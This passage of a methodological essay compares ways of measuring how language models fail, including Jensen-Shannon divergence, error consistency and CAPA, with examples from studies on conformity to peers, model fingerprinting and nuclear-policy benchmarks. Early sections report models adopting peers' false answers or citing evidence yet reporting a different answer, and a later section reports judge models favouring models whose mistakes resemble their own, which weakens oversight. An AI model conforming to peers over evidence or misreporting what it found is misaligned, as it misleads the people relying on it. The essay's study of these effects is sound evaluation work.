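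The paper also makes the more careful claim that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a model that adopts its peers' error from one that abandons the task. It reports that GPT-5.4 fails by adoption on SWE-bench and by disengagement on MultiChallenge and GAIA. The figures support this for MultiChallenge but not for GAIA. With a single reviewer who had endorsed nothing, GPT-5.4 failed in 75% of MultiChallenge runs and adopted the false answer in only 7%. On GAIA, it ignored the false answer in 92% of runs even with no reviewers, when its accuracy was 100%, so ignoring the answer was not a sign of failure. With two reviewers, it failed in 57% of GAIA runs and adopted the false answer in 45.5%, so adoption accounts for about 80% of those failures.

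Reasoning traces give more direct evidence of how a model fails than counts of outcomes do. On SWE-bench, where the named reviewers were a Claude model and a GPT model, GPT-5.4's reasoning scored 3.55 out of 5 for citing the log entries that lead to the right answer, yet only 21% of its final answers were right. In many runs, the model apparently found the evidence and then reported something else. But on GAIA, GPT-5.4 cited almost nothing even when it answered every question correctly, so a thin trace there shows only that the model didn't write down its reasoning.

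The other study, *Recovering Agentic Sovereignty* (Shehata and Li, 2026), also intervenes in how models choose words. Shehata and Li used three smaller open models, Gemma-2 (9B), Llama-3.1 (8B) and Mistral v0.3 (7B), whose word probabilities they could read and change. At each step they ran the model twice, once with its normal instructions and once with an added order to agree with its peers. They heavily penalized any word that the added order made more likely, and the model then chose from the three words that had been most likely under its normal instructions.

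After the intervention, all three models adopted the false answer less often on all three benchmarks, though Mistral's drop on MultiChallenge was within chance. On GAIA, Gemma's adoption rate fell from 64.25% to 31.25% and its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.25%. The paper reports that before the intervention, the models gave way most often to peers from their own family. The intervention result is the paper's best answer to a sceptic, because changing something inside the process changed the behaviour. It supports the view that all three models share a pressure to conform, to different degrees. It does not support opposed mechanisms, and Gemini and Claude were not tested.

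Over 400 runs on GAIA, the intervention cut the rate at which Llama adopted its peers' false answer from 27.5% to 7.75%, but accuracy rose only from 55% to 57.5%. These adoptions made up 61% of Llama's failures before the change and 18% afterwards. With success included as a category, the JSD between the two profiles is 0.063 bits, and more than 99% of it comes from the composition of the failures. This JSD is less than a quarter of the one printed for Gemini and Claude in the April fingerprints, even though the way Llama failed really had changed.

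## The view that a divergence describes outcomes and nothing more

Shehata and Li's results show that the size of a divergence is a poor guide to mechanism, but it may still be a good guide to outcomes. On the descriptive view, a divergence describes only how much outcomes differ, and explaining why they differ takes other evidence.

The best argument for this view is that JSD works well when nobody needs to know why two models' outputs differ. A company that suspects its provider is running a cheaper model than the one it pays for only needs to know whether the outputs match.

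### Identifying a model from single words

*One Token Is Enough* tested JSD on ordinary answers from 165 models rather than on failures, but the calculation is the same. It used ten trivial prompts, such as asking for a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Each prompt came in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, giving 40 combinations, or cells. Most models answered every cell 30 times, and the most expensive ones 15 times, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The answers were far from random. When asked in English for a number up to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while the most common answer was 47 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 53 for Llama 3.3.

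The distance between two models is the average of their divergences, in bits, over all cells in which both models gave at least 10 valid answers. The minimum excludes cells with only a handful of answers, where the divergence would mostly reflect chance. Every remaining cell counts equally, whether it has two possible answers or hundreds.

To measure how much divergence arises by chance, the study split each model's answers into two halves and compared them. The median distance was 0.140 between halves from the same model and 0.463 between halves from different models. A client can therefore reject any endpoint whose distance from a trusted copy of the model exceeds a set threshold. When the threshold is set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With only eight cells (about 120 one-word answers), the error rate is 10.6%.

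JSD was less successful at recovering a model's ancestry. For 59.5% of models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family, against 18.4% by chance. But when the study divided all the models into 19 clusters, the clusters barely matched the known families, scoring 0.023 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which is built on Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. JSD got this model's descent wrong, but it may well be right about how the model now answers, because later training can overwrite what a model inherited.

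The study also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. Their median distance was 0.227, and ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The paper overstates this result when it describes the ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do. The typical distance between distinct models is 0.463. Some pairs exceeded that, including two providers' versions of Llama 3.2 3B, which were 0.716 apart. A provider could have substituted another model, updated the model, or compressed it to save money. A client can ask for an explanation or change provider without knowing the cause.

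How to interpret a distance also depends on the value it is compared with. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was only 0.141 from an open Qwen model. The paper calls the two indistinguishable because the median distance between halves of the same model's answers is 0.140. But those halves usually contained 15 answers per cell, while the paper defines the distance between two models on their full sets of up to 30, and smaller samples diverge more by chance. If the 0.141 comes from full sets, two full sets from a single model would usually be closer than that, so the match is less exact than the paper suggests.

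### Eight models on nuclear policy

Describing outcomes is also useful when there is no correct answer to score. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear escalation, arms control, non-proliferation (stopping other states' weapons programmes) and proliferation (whether to build weapons). The models chose from fixed options, which in the escalation scenarios ranged from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the countries and added sentences to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times.

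Jensen and colleagues averaged each model's answers so that every scenario counted equally, then calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between each pair of models. They used natural logarithms, so the maximum possible distance is 0.83.

Eight models make 28 pairs in each domain. If all the models behaved identically, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false alarms per domain on average. The researchers therefore ran permutation tests with the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The correction ranks the 28 p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/28, the next below 0.05/27, and so on until one fails. The tests used a chi-square statistic rather than the Jensen-Shannon distances, which measure the size of the differences but not their significance.

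| Domain | Scenarios | Pairs that differed significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 76 | 27 of 28 |
| Arms control | 25 | 10 of 28 |
| Non-proliferation | 25 | 5 of 28 |
| Proliferation | 25 | 0 of 28 |

These counts partly reflect the amount of data. The largest distance, calculated from the published shares of valid answers, is about 0.23 in both escalation (Gemini and GLM) and arms control (ERNIE and GLM). But escalation had three times as many scenarios, which makes differences easier to detect.

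The researchers then clustered the models by joining the closest pair first and repeatedly merging the groups whose nearest members were closest. The clusters differed between domains. DeepSeek and GLM were the closest pair in escalation, about 0.04 apart on valid answers, but they were about 0.14 apart in arms control, where they joined only at the last step. This is a reason for caution in predicting a model's advice on treaties from its behaviour in a crisis. The caution applies even if we don't know why the models differ, which Jensen and colleagues say they cannot explain because the companies do not disclose how they trained the models.

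Clustering also produces a tree whether or not the models really differ. It produced one for proliferation, even though no pair of models differed significantly and nearly every answer was against building weapons.

The main analysis counted refusals and unusable answers as two extra categories. Leaving them out changed the clusters slightly in arms control and non-proliferation. Such answers were very rare, but the published figures offer a possible explanation. In non-proliferation, the valid answers of GLM and Llama are almost identical. GLM's are 32.0% no intervention, 60.4% middle intervention and 7.6% high intervention, and Llama's are 32.1%, 60.2% and 7.7%, a distance of about 0.001. But 16 of GLM's 7,020 answers were refusals or unusable, and none of Llama's were. Counting those 16 raises the distance to about 0.028 if they were spread evenly over the scenarios. Llama's nearest neighbour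 is then Qwen, at about 0.015, and these two models join first in the published tree.

A fifth of a percent of the answers can matter this much because a category that only one model uses adds half its share to the JSD, in bits. An equally small difference in a category that both models use usually adds far less. Taking the square root then makes small divergences look larger.

Both versions of the tree are valid. Counting the failures makes sense for someone who needs software to return a usable answer, but not for someone who wants to compare policy preferences. Jensen and colleagues published both, which is right when a result depends on whether failures are counted.

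### What to compare a value with

A divergence is hard to interpret without knowing what the same calculation gives for similar things and for unrelated ones. Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2026) provide both comparisons in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*. They asked people and models to give passages about migrants one of ten labels: four kinds of solidarity, four kinds of anti-solidarity, "mixed" and "none". For each passage with at least three human labels, they turned the human votes into a distribution and compared it with the votes of three models. They also compared people with other people, and shuffled the model labels across passages to get a value for unrelated labels.

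| Compared with human labels | JSD | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from other people | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Votes of three models | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| A single model's label | 0.48–0.50 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Model labels shuffled across passages | 0.69 | 0.75 |

People diverge from each other by 0.35, so a divergence of 0.39 puts the three models 88% of the way from shuffled labels to human agreement. Without that comparison, 0.39 would look like a serious mismatch, because it is about four times the divergence between the example models A and B.

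That percentage probably makes the models look slightly better than it should. Comparing people with people required splitting each passage's annotators into smaller groups, and smaller groups diverge more by chance. But the comparison also makes single models look worse, because they put all their weight on one label. If two of three people choose one label and the third chooses another, a model that picks the majority label still diverges from them by 0.19 bits.

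The shuffled labels also show that an overall profile leaves out which passage got which label. Shuffling changes that, but not how often a model uses each label. A researcher who pooled all the passages into one profile per model would therefore get exactly the same JSD for the real labels as for the shuffled ones. Kostikova and colleagues could tell them apart only because they calculated the divergence passage by passage.

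Another useful baseline is how much a model's own answers change when the question changes. In the nuclear benchmark's escalation scenarios, ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often (8.3%) and GLM most often (22.9%). If we sort answers only into nuclear and non-nuclear, the JSD between the two models is 0.03 bits. But GLM chose a nuclear option in 9.5% of answers when advising Israel and in 55% when advising North Korea. The JSD between those two profiles is 0.18 bits, about six times the JSD between ERNIE and GLM.

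### When another measure disagrees

Even with a baseline, JSD can miss differences that matter. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, asked six models to predict how 20 security professionals had answered a published survey on handling alarms. They scored the similarity between the predicted and real distributions as 1 − JSD, and by this score the models looked close to the humans. They then used the chi-square divergence,

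χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

where P is the model's distribution and Q the human one. This showed large mismatches for most of the models.

The measures disagree because chi-square divides each squared difference by the human share, so an error on a rare answer counts heavily. Suppose 14 professionals choose the first option, five the second and one the third, which gives shares of 70%, 25% and 5%. A model predicts 60%, 20% and 20%. The JSD is 0.04 bits, for a similarity of 0.96. The chi-square divergence is 0.47, and the score that Giarimpampa and colleagues derive from it, 1/(1 + χ²), is only 0.68. Almost all of the 0.47 comes from the third option, for which the model predicted four times the human share. The researchers' general explanation is that the models reproduced the overall shape of the human answers but put too much weight on rare options.

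Chi-square is not necessarily more accurate than JSD, which is steadier with small samples. With 20 respondents, one person is 5% of the sample. If that person had chosen differently, the third option would have had a share of zero and the chi-square divergence would have been infinite. JSD also does not always make models look good. When the same researchers compared models with annual surveys of security teams from 2017 to 2025, similarity by JSD was low in every year.

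The choice depends on which differences matter, and neither formula accounts for that. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons in 1.9% of escalation answers and Claude never did. Many people would consider this the most important difference between the two models, but it contributes only about 0.01 of the 0.05 bits of divergence. The difference in how often they threatened conventional force contributes about three times as much. Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that JSD does not measure whether a change in behaviour is desirable. When some outcomes are more serious than others, they suggest assigning each outcome a loss Cᵢ and reporting the expected loss, Σ pᵢCᵢ, alongside the divergence.

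### Authors who limit their own claims

Some researchers still describe their results as patterns of behaviour when they have much better evidence about causes than a divergence provides. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents accurate search results, misleading ones, or none, and kept everything else the same. On a set of questions that require several facts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with accurate results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading ones. Corrupting only the first search result caused much of this model's drop in performance. GPT-4o still performed well after one misleading result, but its performance fell sharply when the misleading results continued.

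Zhang and colleagues named these patterns "concentrated anchoring" and "distributed trust collapse". They describe the names as "descriptive labels for the observed failure patterns, not claims of a single underlying mechanism", although the names sound like mechanisms.

In *Poison Valleys*, Skarich (2026) went further by deliberately introducing causes of failure. Skarich gave models two programming tasks, along with a plausible but false idea about how the software worked, and tested which requirements their code broke. Different false ideas led to different patterns of broken requirements. The association between idea and pattern was 0.475 for one task and 0.314 for the other, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But one false idea could produce several patterns, and several ideas could produce the same pattern. Skarich calls the results "behavioral signatures of controlled conditions,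 not claims about hidden internal states".

Neither study uses JSD, but their caution applies more strongly to it, because both authors knew what they had changed, whereas a researcher who compares the failure profiles of two finished models has changed nothing and knows only that the outcomes differ.

### Whether a description can guide a repair

One objection is that people study failures in order to fix them, so a description that does not help with that is of limited use. Skarich's own experiment gives an example. In one task, a program had to claim a batch of records from a queue and release all of them if anything went wrong. Code can leave some records claimed after an error if it is built on any of three false ideas: that undoing the outer operation is enough, that checking each step in advance prevents errors, or that locking the queue prevents them. A failure profile would put all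 of these failures in one category, even though the programmer has a different misunderstanding to correct in each case.

An engineer learns even less from the JSD than from the profile. A value of 0.096 bits does not show which categories differ or which model does worse in them. JSD is also symmetric, so a repair that changes one profile into another has the same value as damage that changes it back.

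Defenders of the descriptive view can reply that many decisions do not involve repairing a model. Clients want to know whether they are getting the model they paid for, and buyers want to know how their options differ. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work on risk at financial companies, propose measuring divergence before deployment, when testing safeguards, and while a system is in use. A large change is a reason to look at the individual answers and find the cause.

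Researchers can also correct for errors without explaining them. The models in the German study used the label "none" too often, which distorted estimates of how attitudes had changed over the decades. Kostikova and colleagues used a sample of human labels to learn how the models' votes related to human judgements, then adjusted the estimates to match. In a test that used about 20% of the human labels, the typical error in the estimated shares of the detailed labels fell from 8.6 to 4.0 percentage points. The models still mislabelled passages, but the estimates of historical trends became more accurate.

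Knowing what went wrong also does not guarantee that it can be fixed. Zhang and colleagues added a check that repeated each search and rejected inconsistent results. When most results were corrupted, the check rejected nearly all the bad ones for Qwen2.5-7B and let none through. Performance still improved only a little, because the model then had to rely on its own limited knowledge. The same check made Llama-3.1-8B perform worse.

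The objection is right about JSD itself, a single number that can show that something changed but not what to do about it. It is weaker against the failure profiles used to calculate JSD, especially when their categories are specific. Skarich suggests returning failed code to the model with a list of the requirements it broke, then checking whether the second attempt is better. This would guide the repair using only outcomes, but Skarich has not yet tested it.

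## The view that models should be compared task by task

A failure profile leaves out which tasks the model failed, however specific its categories are. Some researchers think this is the most useful information, because whether one model can catch or make up for another's mistakes depends on it.

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks and each fails 20, 10 by calling the wrong tool and 10 by stopping early. Their failure profiles are identical, so the JSD is 0 regardless of which tasks each model fails. If they fail the same 20 tasks, running both solves no more tasks than running one. If their failures don't overlap, at least one model succeeds on every task. Counting success as a category doesn't distinguish these cases, because both models succeed on 80 tasks either way. Even when the models fail the same tasks, one may call the wrong tool exactly where the other stops early, and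 the JSD is still 0.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) raised this objection in a study of image recognition. It argued that KL divergence scores and comparisons of confusion matrices (tables of which classes a system mistakes for which) lose crucial information because they pool individual trials.

### Measuring agreement on tasks

The simplest alternative is the rate of agreement when both models are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use it for multiple-choice questions:

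agreement when both are wrong = (questions both get wrong with the same answer) / (questions both get wrong)

On a question with k options, two models that choose wrong answers at random agree with probability 1/(k − 1), which is 1/3 for four options. The measure does not account for how often the models fail together, so two models that fail together on only one question score 100% if they give the same answer to it.

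Error consistency, the measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced, considers only whether each answer is right. Let c_obs be the share of tasks on which the models are both right or both wrong, and let a and b be their accuracies. If their failures were independent, this share would be

c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

and error consistency is the excess over chance, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

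error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, can be applied to two models' right and wrong answers. It is 1 if the models fail exactly the same tasks and 0 if their failures overlap only as much as expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because two models that are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of tasks.

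Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency in two ways. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that answers drawn from the two models match:

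c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options o. Expected agreement is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. CAPA is then (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp), as before. If only the final answers are available, the chosen option gets a probability of 1.

If the 100 tasks in the example are four-option questions, the measures come out as follows:

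| The models fail | JSD | Agreement when both are wrong | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 20, with the same wrong answers | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| The same 20, with different wrong answers | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.42 |
| No task in common | 0 | undefined | −0.25 | −0.15 |

One could also keep the tasks separate by applying JSD to the two models' answer probabilities on each question. Goel and colleagues object that this does not adjust for accuracy, since two accurate models both put most of their probability on the right option and so look similar. But if a model splits its probability evenly between the two options of every question, its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is 0, because their sampled answers would match only as often as chance predicts. Their JSD would also be 0, which for JSD correctly means that they are identical.

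### How often models share mistakes

Language models make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance. Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42.3% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on the Helm questions. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 12.7% and 33.3% of the time.

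Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm after adjusting for other features. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 13.5 points higher on Helm, compared with 5 points on Hugging Face. Goel and colleagues also found, using CAPA on 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

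Task-level data can reveal connections between models that a profile would miss. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models. Unrelated models could easily have similar profiles, but they would be very unlikely to give the same wrong answer to so many questions.

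Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

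Majority voting also suffers when models fail on the same questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models' average accuracy was about 0.75. If 15 models of that accuracy failed independently, a majority of them would be right about 98% of the time, so these models' failures were far from independent.

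The paper also reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but this figure is harder to interpret. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models picking wrong options at random would already average 67%, because the share is 100% when they match, which happens a third of the time, and 50% when they don't.

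Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they conclude that capability matters more than the provider. This is partly because of the models' accuracies, which alone would lead Opus and Gemini to both be right on 79% of questions, and Opus and Sonnet on 70%. Using error consistency or CAPA would remove this effect of accuracy.

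### Why pairs are not enough

Comparing models two at a time also loses information. Suppose models A, B and C attempt four tasks, with two possible patterns of failure:

| Task | Failures in pattern 1 | Failures in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A |
| 2 | A and C | B |
| 3 | B and C | C |
| 4 | none | A, B and C |

In both patterns, each model fails two tasks and each pair shares exactly one failure, so every pairwise measure of right and wrong answers is the same for both patterns. But in pattern 1 at least one model succeeds on each task, while in pattern 2 all three fail task 4.

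*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies this to systems that send a question to several models and return one of their answers. Such a system cannot succeed on a question that every model gets wrong. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, which limits accuracy to 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it is based on 17 problems, but its 95% interval, from 3.0% to 8.1%, is still above the prediction.

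Question format also affects the result. Chen asked 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model, but without them, 10 questions were missed by every model. When dozens of models choose among four options, at least one will often guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide failures that the models would otherwise share.

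### Nearly identical profiles in a recommendation study

*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between profiles and task-level agreement. The researchers asked OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for product recommendations and examined 7,763 cases in which neither company's model recommended a relevant brand. They put each failure into one of three categories: the brand appeared in neither the model's searches nor its answer ("not found"), in the searches but not the answer ("not mentioned"), or in the answer but without a recommendation ("not recommended").

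| OpenAI's model | Anthropic: not found | Anthropic: not mentioned | Anthropic: not recommended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not found | 7,313 | 117 | 82 | 7,512 |
| Not mentioned | 114 | 21 | 36 | 171 |
| Not recommended | 30 | 4 | 46 | 80 |
| Total | 7,457 | 142 | 164 | 7,763 |

Based on the totals, the failure profiles are 96.8%, 2.2% and 1.0% for OpenAI and 96.1%, 1.8% and 2.1% for Anthropic. The JSD between them is about 0.0015 bits.

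The models failed in the same category in 95.1% of cases, which is the paper's main result. But 7,313 of the 7,763 cases are in a single cell, where neither model found the brand. Since each model puts about 96% of its failures in that category, chance alone would produce agreement in 93.0% of cases. Cohen's kappa is therefore

(0.9507 − 0.9301) / (1 − 0.9301) ≈ 0.29

The profiles barely constrain kappa. With the row and column totals fixed, moving cases between cells can produce any kappa from about −0.03 to 0.85, while the JSD stays at 0.0015 bits.

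In the 450 cases outside the largest cell, the models agreed only 67 times (14.9%). Jack and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement on the other two categories is much weaker. This figure slightly understates agreement, because leaving out that cell removes most of the agreements and none of the disagreements. Even so, only about five agreements would be expected by chance. The models agreed most when a brand was mentioned but not recommended. OpenAI's model treated 80 brands this way, and Anthropic's did the same with 46 of them. Of the 171 brands that OpenAI's model found but did not mention, Anthropic's model also found but did not mention only 21.

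The authors put more weight on the rise in agreement from 81.2% for the leading brands in a market to 99.6% for small regional ones, which they argue the skewed totals cannot explain. But the share of cases in which neither model found the brand rises by a similar amount, from 76.8% to 99.6%. In the remaining cases, agreement fell from about 19% for leading brands to about 5% for mid-market ones.

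The two companies' models also seem to work differently. Anthropic's models recommended a brand without any trace of it in their searches 43–52% of the time, compared with 8–29% for OpenAI's. The two companies' recommendations overlapped by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50–0.61 for repeated runs of the same model. So the models had almost identical failure profiles even though they chose different brands and apparently relied on different sources. Jack and colleagues attribute the shared failures to an external limit, the scarcity of online information about small brands.

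### Agreement because a task is hard

That explanation points to the main weakness of task-level comparison, which is that two models may fail the same task simply because it is hard. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks are hard and the other 80 are easy. Two models each fail a hard task with probability 0.8 and an easy one with probability 0.05, and within each group their failures are independent. Each model fails 20 tasks on average, and they share about 13 of these failures. If each model's failures were spread at random over all 100 tasks, they would share about four. Their error consistency is 0.56, and all of it comes from the difficulty of the tasks.

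Bad questions can also make models fail alike. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct, so the strongest agreement in the study was mostly evidence of errors in the test. Among the hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark, two relied on a document that the models did not have, one on a ruling issued after their training, and one on an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

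Models can also share biases that have little to do with a question's content. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the answer options and found that some of a model's apparent confidence came from the order of the options. Two models that both favour the first option would often give the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all questions and all wrong answers alike. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty does not explain why more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their finding is about the trend, and does not show how much of the agreement at any one level of capability comes from difficulty.

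Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for tempting wrong answers directly. They asked 38 models every question five times, on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of all the comparisons in which at least one was wrong. They then worked out how often this would happen by chance:

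expected agreement = [p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)] × h

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and h is how often the other 36 models choose the same answer when they are wrong on the same question. If nearly every model chooses the same wrong option, h is high and agreement on that option counts for little.

The correction is incomplete, because the part in brackets still assumes that hard questions don't make the models fail together. In the example with 20 hard tasks, if wrong answers match half the time for every pair of models, the corrected agreement is still about 0.20.

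Comparing pairs of models is more informative because every pair answered the same questions. Tieman and Markou estimated how different two models are by compressing their answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts, since texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. Corrected agreement averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, the rank correlation between difference and corrected agreement averaged −0.216 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. The relationship is weak, but difficulty alone cannot easily explain why some pairs share more mistakes than others on the same test.

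Agreement is also only partial evidence about how models work. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies, and point out that two different sorting algorithms always produce the same output. Their claim that zero consistency rules out a shared strategy works for systems that always give the same answer to the same input, but it is less safe for language models whose output is partly random. If a model had the same 20% chance of failing every task, two runs of it would have an error consistency of about 0. Researchers therefore need to compare runs of the same model before interpreting its low agreement with another model.

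### A compromise within classes of task

All these measures require both models' results on the same individual tasks. Someone with only two published profiles can calculate JSD but not error consistency or CAPA. Goel and colleagues urge developers to publish models' answers to each question alongside benchmark scores. Even with those answers, "the same wrong answer" has a clear meaning only when tasks have fixed options or short answers, and an agent can fail a long task in many ways.

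Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, offer a compromise that needs less data. Their class-level error divergence (CLED) applies JSD separately within each true class. In image recognition, the true class is what a picture really shows, and the failure categories are the things a system mistakes it for. For class i, let πᵢᴬ and πᵢᴮ be the two systems' error profiles. Then

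CLED(A, B) = Σ wᵢ JSD(πᵢᴬ, πᵢᴮ)

where wᵢ is the number of errors that the two systems made in that class, added together. Before calculating the shares, Xu and colleagues add 0.5 to every count, so that no category has a share of exactly zero.

The same idea could work for agents, with types of task as the classes. Suppose model A's 10 wrong tool calls are all on database tasks and its 10 early stops are all on web tasks, while model B has the reverse pattern. The JSD between their overall profiles is 0. Within each type of task it is 1 bit, or 0.73 bits after adding 0.5 to each count. The formula weights each type of task by its number of errors, so it gives a total of about 29, which would grow with the size of the test. Dividing by the 40 errors gives an average of 0.73 bits.

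CLED requires only a table of errors for each class, and the two systems don't have to be tested on the same items. In tests on image classifiers and people, Xu and colleagues found that a similarity score based on CLED closely tracked how often two systems made the same mistake on the same image. They warn that such measures may be unreliable when systems are almost always right. CLED cannot show which tasks within a class a model failed. If both models in the original example make 10 wrong tool calls on database tasks and 10 early stops on web tasks, CLED is 0 whether they failed the same 20 tasks or had no failed tasks in common.

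Difficulty can also affect CLED. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare the mistakes people made on images with different distortions, such as blurring or added noise. How hard the images were to recognise affected the pattern of mistakes much more than the type of distortion did.

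## How many failures a comparison needs

Splitting failures by type of task, as CLED does, leaves fewer of them in each profile, and a JSD calculated from small counts comes out too high. Two models that fail in exactly the same way will still seem to differ, and the fewer failures they have, the larger the apparent difference.

In the extreme case, we have only one failure from each model. The JSD is then 0 if the two failures have the same label and 1 bit, the maximum, if they don't, because the profiles have no category in common. Suppose we compare the example model A, whose failures are 50% wrong tool calls, 30% early stops and 20% wrong answers, with an exact copy. Two failures, one drawn at random from each, will have different labels 62% of the time (1 − 0.5² − 0.3² − 0.2²), so the average JSD between A and its copy is 0.62 bits.

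Collecting more failures shrinks this error but never quite removes it. Even if two models are identical, one sample will by chance contain a few more early stops than the other. JSD is never negative, so these chance differences can only push it above zero, and averaging over many comparisons doesn't cancel them out. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015) make the same point about word counts in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*. Two samples from the same distribution have a positive divergence on average, even though the true value is zero.

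### The noise floor

The size of this error follows from a standard statistical test. The G-test, or likelihood-ratio test, asks whether two sets of counts could have come from the same distribution. It compares the observed count O in each category for each model with the count E that we would expect if both models had the same profile:

G = 2 Σ O ln(O/E)

Suppose each model has n failures. The first has npᵢ failures in category i and the second has nqᵢ. If they shared a profile, our best estimate of it would be the average profile M, so E is nmᵢ for both. Then

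G = 2n Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + 2n Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ) = 2n [KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)] = 4n × JSD

with JSD in nats. This gives JSD another meaning, which *Extending the Recursive Jensen-Shannon Segmentation of Biological Sequences* (2009) uses to find boundaries in DNA: it measures how much better two separate distributions fit the data than a single one does.

When two models really do share a profile, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of categories. The mean of that distribution is K − 1. The average JSD between identical models, called the noise floor, is therefore about

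(K − 1) / 4n nats

The entropy form of JSD, H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)], leads to the same result. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) restates a classical result that an entropy calculated from n observations in K categories is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. With n failures from each model, H(P) and H(Q) are each too low by that amount, while H(M) uses all 2n failures and is too low by half as much. The estimated JSD is therefore too high by about (K − 1)/(4n) nats.

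For eight categories, the formula gives these values in bits:

| Failures per model | Average JSD between identical models | Value that 5% of identical pairs exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 44 | 0.057 | 0.115 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0051 |

A reported divergence of 0.1 bits would be strong evidence of a difference if each model had 100 failures. With 44 failures each, it would fall just short of the 5% significance threshold, and with 13 each, it would be smaller than the average divergence measured between identical models.

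The error also affects models that do differ. A and B have a true JSD of 0.096 bits over three categories, but estimates from 13 failures per model would average about 0.16 bits.

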